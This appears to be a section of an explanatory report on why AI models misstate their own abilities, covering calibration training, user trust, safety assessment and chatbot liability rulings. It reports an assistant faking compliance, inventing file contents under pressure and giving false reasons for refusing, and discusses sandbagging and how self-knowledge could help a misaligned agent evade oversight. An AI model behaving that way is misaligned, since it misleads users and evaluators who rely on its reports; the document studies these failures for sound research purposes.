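Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied a similar reward to multi-step tasks. An agent in a text-based simulation of household chores estimated at every step whether it would eventually succeed. Four versions of the training cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate.

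Much of that improvement came from learning that failure was likely. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agents' average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A program that always gave 5.7% as its confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so at best they did slightly better than that program.

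Discrimination did improve early in the task, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agents got better at recognizing which chores they would fail, but no better at telling a promising attempt from a hopeless one at the same chore. In a second text game, the training improved this second skill in the first few steps. An assistant with only the first skill could warn a user that a kind of task is usually beyond it, but it wouldn't know when to abandon an attempt that was going badly.

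### Fewer false denials, more false claims

The invented assistant from the section on testing could do 70 of 100 tasks. Suppose its developer trains it to say "I can" more often, and half of its denials turn into claims regardless of whether they were true:

| | False denials (of 70) | False claims (of 30) | Correct statements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 (20%) | 18 (60%) | 68 |
| Says "I can" more often | 7 (10%) | 24 (80%) | 69 |
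| Has better information | 7 (10%) | 9 (30%) | 84 |

The training halves the false denials but adds six false claims. Training the assistant to say "I can't" more often would reduce false claims but add false denials. To reduce both errors, the assistant needs information that separates the tasks it can do from those it can't, such as an accurate tool list or the result of an attempt. The last row shows the result if this information halved both errors.

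Nobody seems to have shown that a remedy lowers both errors in what a chatbot says about its own features. Guan and colleagues come closest, but in another setting. The 8B model's wrong answers fell from 26% to 2% of all Countdown replies, and it solved slightly more puzzles, so its extra refusals can't have replaced many correct solutions. But the models rarely refused to begin with, so the study doesn't test whether the method can correct a model that denies too much. In Paturi and colleagues' study, telling models their tools were optional helped only two of the six models on both kinds of question.

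General improvements in models may not reduce these errors. On the paired tasks of Liu and colleagues, the best of 17 models handled both versions correctly 59.5% of the time, and 13 models scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at stopping when appropriate.

The gains from training also shrink on unfamiliar tasks, as the Sudoku results and Damani and colleagues' ECE of 0.21 show. Connecting a new tool after training is the change most likely to produce a false denial in a real product, but none of these training studies did this and then asked the model about the tool. A list generated from the settings would include the new tool immediately, although a model with a strong learned disclaimer might still ignore the list.

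A new model version may respond differently to the same list, instructions and error messages, as Sonnet 5.5 did to a search tool's refusal. Corrections based on the old model's results may no longer fit, and a replacement that the developer trained separately won't have the old model's habit of giving up. The operator therefore has to measure both error rates again after each model change, including the one that the last remedy was not meant to fix.

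## What a false denial should do to trust

A user who has caught a chatbot falsely saying "I can't" has to decide how much to believe its next statement. Her trust is warranted if she relies on the chatbot as far as it is reliable, and because it is reliable. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tests the second condition by whether her trust could change if the system became better or worse at the job. Someone who believes every denial because "a computer must know what it can do" fails this test, even if the denials happen to be true. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also says that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

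People can trust the same assistant for one thing and not another. After an assistant says it can't make images and then makes a good one, the user has reason to trust its performance more and its statements about itself less. She has learned little about its honesty, because it would have said the same thing whether it was lying or repeating an outdated disclaimer. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) summarizes an older account that bases trustworthiness on ability, benevolence and integrity. On that account, most false denials are failures of ability, since the assistant is bad at describing itself.

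### Giving up or pushing past

The obvious harm of a false denial is that people give up on something that works. A Replit customer who believed a rollback was impossible might have spent days rebuilding a database that one click would have restored. She would probably never have learned that the rollback worked, so she would have had no reason to trust the agent's statements less.

A user who finds out that a chatbot's denial was false may learn to keep pressing after every "I can't", including the true ones. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what happens when users press on after a true denial. It covers chats from 2023 and 2024 with a free assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The assistant had no tools, so it was right whenever it said it couldn't browse the web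 or run code.

The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 chats involving the programming language Python, then reviewed the likely candidates by hand. In 450 chats, the user's request presupposed an ability that the assistant lacked. The four most common assumptions were:

| The user assumed the assistant could | Chats | Chats with an explicit "I can't" | Users who assumed it again in another chat |
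|---|---|---|---|
| Read web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculate like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Produce images, audio or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

Of the 450 chats, 138 (30.7%) contained an explicit refusal. The researchers counted these by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access", so they missed less direct admissions. They also describe four other kinds of response but didn't count them. Sometimes the assistant gave a warning, for example that its code might not fit a web page it hadn't seen. Sometimes it did a different task, such as writing a program to draw the requested picture. It also attempted sums and short programs without mentioning that it had no calculator or way to run code.

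In the last kind, the assistant pretended to comply. When one user asked for a reminder to make a phone call in two days, it replied that it had set one. It gave other users summaries of web pages it could not have opened.

Users who repeated or revised a request after a denial sometimes got an answer, but the form of the reply would not have shown them whether it was made up. In one chat, the assistant said it couldn't run the code for a probability problem and that the sum was too complicated to do by hand. When the user asked for an approximation, it worked one out. In another, a user asked for the contents of a log file, and the assistant correctly said it had no access to one. After repeated requests, it made up the file's contents.

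A user who pushed past all 26 denials from the hypothetical assistant in the section on testing would find 14 working abilities but risk 12 made-up results. She can limit that risk by insisting only when she can check the outcome, such as by opening an image or looking for a sent email.

Users may correct their expectations faster when a failure is visible. None of the 62 people who wanted images or other non-text output asked for one again in another of the chats studied, while 26 of the 144 who wanted the assistant to read web pages did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an assistant can easily fake having read a page but not a picture. They also offer a less flattering explanation, which is that people who saw a request fail may simply have stopped using the assistant. (They identified users by internet address, which is only a rough guide.)

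The assistant sometimes gave a wrong reason for a refusal. It declined one request to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, but it had no internet access and couldn't have done it anyway. Saying "I won't" when the real reason is "I can't" could mislead a user as badly as the reverse. Someone who believed it might give up a legitimate project, or try to persuade the assistant that the project was ethical, which would not have helped.

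### How people react to refusals and errors

People judge a refusal partly by its style, which is no guide to whether the refusal is true. Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, I Cannot*, compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about technical limits and the other about policy restrictions. Participants found a brief denial with no reason the most frustrating, and rated it less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

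In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues found a similar preference when 480 people rated responses to potentially harmful requests. The style of the response affected ratings far more than why the person had asked. People gave the highest ratings to partial help, which offered general information but no actionable details.

A developer who follows these preferences could make false denials more harmful. If an assistant curtly says it can't make an image, an annoyed user may try again and discover that it can. If it apologizes and offers a description for a human designer, as Gemini did when asked for a flyer, the user may accept and hire one. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how accurately an assistant describes its abilities.

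People also have to decide how much to infer from one error about the next task. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

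The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had treated the tool's record as its true accuracy, their expected reward would have fallen by 44%, from 45 cents after one error to 25 cents after five, but their bids fell by only 22%. It was partly sensible for bids to fall less, because ten attempts are a small sample and participants already had their own views of AI.

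A false denial might be especially damaging to trust because it looks like an error on an easy task, since people seldom have trouble saying whether they can draw. In earlier experiments by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, people judged a system less accurate after it failed at something easy than at something hard. In the diagram experiment, however, bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' general expectations of AI somewhat more. The errors were bad diagrams rather than false statements, so the result is only a rough guide to how people react to "I can't".

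One bad experience can also cause an overreaction. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people trusted an AI's help with a prediction and it did worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less on the next prediction and their own accuracy fell. The AI was better than they were on average, so they would have done better to keep relying on it.

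Confident output may instead increase trust, even when it is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues cite spreadsheet research that predates chatbots, in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong computed value than to reject a correct one. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it, although nothing indicated whether the values were right. People may believe an assistant that says "I've set your reminder" for the same reason.

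The errors people notice are also a biased sample. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways that agents fail when they carry out tasks for someone, including misreporting what they did. Participants thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. The study collected impressions and did not test what people detect, but its findings fit the difference between the two errors about abilities. A user can tell that "I can't make images" was false as soon as an image appears, but may not learn that "I've sent the email" was false until somebody complains that it never arrived. A user who judges an assistant by the errors she has caught may therefore worry too much about false denials and too little about false claims.

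### From one false statement to the others

Should a false denial also lower trust in everything else a model says about itself? In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) makes a similar argument about models that developers have trained to deny having preferences or experiences, writing that such a model "cannot be trusted to self-report accurately on anything else".

DeTure compares the model to an employee whose company has trained them to deny having opinions about their work. Anyone who learned of this would trust all of the employee's self-reports less. DeTure also cites experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. In one, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions. In another, making 1% of the training examples misaligned reduced honest behavior by more than 20%. If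 training a model to deny preferences works the same way, it could make the model's other self-reports less accurate too.

DeTure's data come from 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", responded to it, and then answered a survey about what the writing had been like. Models that denied having preferences at the start later denied having experiences in 52% to 63% of conversations, compared with 10% to 16% for the rest. This is reasonable evidence that one learned habit produces both denials. But both denials concern the model's inner life, so the result doesn't show that the habit affects statements about image tools or code.

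It is also unclear whether the denials were false. A model that says it has no preferences and then picks a prompt may just be doing what the user asked. DeTure acknowledges that the benchmark measures whether self-reports are coherent, not whether they are accurate. If a model instead denies a product feature, such as image generation, and then produces an image, the image proves the denial false. But such a denial often comes from a training example that was true when somebody wrote it, so the training didn't reward the model for saying something false.

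Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the study, almost never denied having preferences or experiences, but in the experiments by Ezra and colleagues it was right only 32% of the time about whether it would answer a request. This doesn't refute DeTure's argument, because bad self-reports can have several causes. But it makes the argument look less useful in practice, since a user can't assume that a model without trained denials reports reliably on itself.

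DeTure suggests testing the argument directly by training models to deny consciousness, or to stop denying it, and seeing whether their unrelated self-reports change. The experiment could easily include questions about tools. Until somebody runs it, the claim about "anything else" is a hypothesis.

Šekrst responds to DeTure's conclusion with "We will not go that far", but accepts the narrower claim that a model's statements about its inner life are not evidence about it if developers trained the model to make that kind of statement. This applies equally to "I am conscious" and "I am not conscious".

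Šekrst's reasoning is that testimony needs the right kind of cause. If someone says it is raining, the listener learns something because the rain helped cause the statement. A recording of the same sentence tells her nothing about today's weather, even if it happens to be raining. Šekrst therefore proposes three conditions for treating a model's report as evidence about its inner states:

- The report stays the same when the question is framed differently.
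- The "I" in the report refers to the system that produced it.
- Either no stage of training made this wording the model's default, or the report demonstrably depends on an internal state that researchers can identify in some other way.

The small models in Šekrst's study failed. For instance, the finished OLMo 2 model described a human's day in 24 of 25 attempts when asked to write a diary entry as itself.

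Šekrst wrote these conditions for inner states, but the idea behind the third also works well for abilities. If removing the image tool changes a model's answer from "I can" to "I can't", the tool helped cause the original answer. A model could pass this test for its tools and still fail Šekrst's test for its inner states, so an error about one shouldn't automatically discredit statements about the other.

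### How far trust should fall

A false denial should lower trust in another statement only to the extent that the same process may have produced both. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that her assistant answers questions about its features from an accurate tool list, and a 20% chance that it answers from old training text. It would be right 95% of the time using the list and half the time using the training text. Before she sees any error, its next statement about a feature has a 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% chance of being right.

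The assistant then wrongly says that it can't make images. This would be a rare mistake with the list and a common one with the old text, so the chance that it uses the list drops to

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 29%.

Her trust in the chatbot's next statement about a feature, such as "I can't read audio files", should fall to about 63% (0.29 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.5).

If the assistant next runs a page counter and reports that her contract has 12 pages, the false denial gives her no reason to doubt the number, because the count comes from a program regardless of where the assistant gets its answers about its features.

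Often she won't know whether two statements have the same source. Suppose she also trusted the assistant at 86% on its message limit, and thinks there is a 50% chance that this answer comes from the same process as the false denial. Her trust should then fall to 74%, half as far as it would if she were certain of a shared source. DeTure's conclusion in effect assumes a 100% chance of a shared source for everything a model says about itself. Deliberate deception would be a shared source for many statements, but a single false denial is weak evidence of it.

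A false denial can make an assistant's "I can" more believable. Suppose half the tasks a user asks about are possible, and her assistant is equally likely to be timid or overeager. A timid assistant denies being able to do 40% of the tasks it can do and claims to be able to do 10% of those it can't, while for an overeager one the figures are 10% and 40%. At first, "I can" and "I can't" each have a 75% chance of being true. After she sees one false denial, the assistant is 80% likely to be timid. Its next "I can't" then has a 71% chance of being true, and its next "I can" has an 80% chance.

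### Why safety assessors need performance tests

A false denial matters more when someone is assessing whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. If the assessor believes it, the developer may release the model without safeguards it needs. Assessors also ask about the kind of unpleasant subject that made Claude 3 Sonnet deny it could draw. They therefore shouldn't drop a test because the model says it would fail.

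Assessors need to test a chatbot's abilities instead of relying on its own account of them. A failed test proves less than a successful one, so their report should also state how hard they tried to get the chatbot to succeed.

A model's statements can still help assessors decide what to test first. A claim that it can do something dangerous, for example, is worth checking early. The risk is that the statement ends up in the final report as a finding. Šekrst points out that self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect and cite, and argues for excluding inadmissible ones rather than giving them less weight, since readers take a first-person sentence as testimony. Excluding them seems too strict for someone deciding whether to try an image tool, but it is about right for a safety assessment, where one false "I can't" could outweigh many true ones.

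### Better self-knowledge helps and harms

Delegating to models would be safer if they predicted their own abilities more accurately, because they would be less likely to start risky tasks they couldn't finish. An accurate "I can't" would also let the user give the job to someone else before anything went wrong.

Barkan and colleagues point out that the same knowledge could make a misused agent more effective. If someone instructs an agent to carry out a cyberattack, one failed action may alert the defenders. Suppose the agent has ten possible methods, two of which would work, and can try only one. Picking at random gives it a 20% chance of success. If it can recognize four of the eight methods that would fail, it can pick from the remaining six, and its chance rises to 33%, even though it is no better at carrying out any of the methods.

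A misaligned agent would have similar uses for self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues mention gaining resources, getting around human oversight and sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's true ability on a test. To reach a chosen score, a model has to know which questions it could answer. Suppose it wants to solve exactly 40 of 100 tasks and believes it succeeds at 80% of those it tries. It tries 50 and deliberately fails the other 50. If its actual success rate is 50%, it solves only 25. Barkan and colleagues think current models would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice. They conclude that overconfidence limits some of these risks for now, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

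Keeping models ignorant of their abilities would be a poor safety measure. Every user would have to deal with overconfident agents, while a malicious user could partly correct for the overconfidence by testing an agent on practice targets. Any protection would also end as soon as a new model was better calibrated.

Users could get part of the benefit without improving the agent's own knowledge. A separate program could forecast the agent's success from its past results and decide when to call in a person, without showing the agent the forecast. This is plausible because other models often predict a model's success about as well as the model itself does. An attacker could build the same kind of program, but the agent would not have the forecasts during every task.

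### Who answers for a wrong statement

Courts have started to decide who is responsible when a chatbot gives false information. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim.

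Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. According to the ruling, which GZERO Media quotes, the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot.

A court in Hamburg also held a company responsible in a case about harm to a third party. The Grok chatbot had falsely stated on the social network X that a German association received government money. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the court ruled that operators are liable for their chatbots' false or defamatory statements if the public can see them.

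A Chinese court reached a different result. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he challenged it, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, Sixth Tone reported. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the law firm Gowling WLG notes that the judgment is final. The court said an AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights", as quoted by City News Service, so the chatbot's promise did not count as a binding offer. It also treated the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product, so a claimant has to prove fault and actual damage, according to CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*.

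None of these cases concerned a chatbot's statement about its own abilities, so we can only infer how they apply. The Air Canada ruling fits best when a company's chatbot describes that company's service. If an airline's assistant says "I've canceled your booking" but hasn't, a customer who loses her refund as a result is in much the same position as Moffatt. If it says "This fare can't be refunded" when the fare is refundable, she may also have a case, because the statement is as much about the airline's service as about the chatbot.

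A denial that concerns only the chatbot's own abilities, such as "I can't make images", is a harder case. The user may have lost only time, or a result that she can't prove she would have got. Under the Hangzhou court's approach, she would also have to show that the company was at fault, and a first random error might not be enough. The company would presumably find it harder to defend itself if it had ignored many complaints about the same false denial.

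The Hangzhou ruling also suggests that in China, a chatbot's "I can do that" is not a promise by the company. In the Air Canada case, the airline was responsible for the chatbot's information whether or not the chatbot could make promises. In both countries, a customer would be wise to save the conversation, since the chatbot may give a different answer when she asks again.
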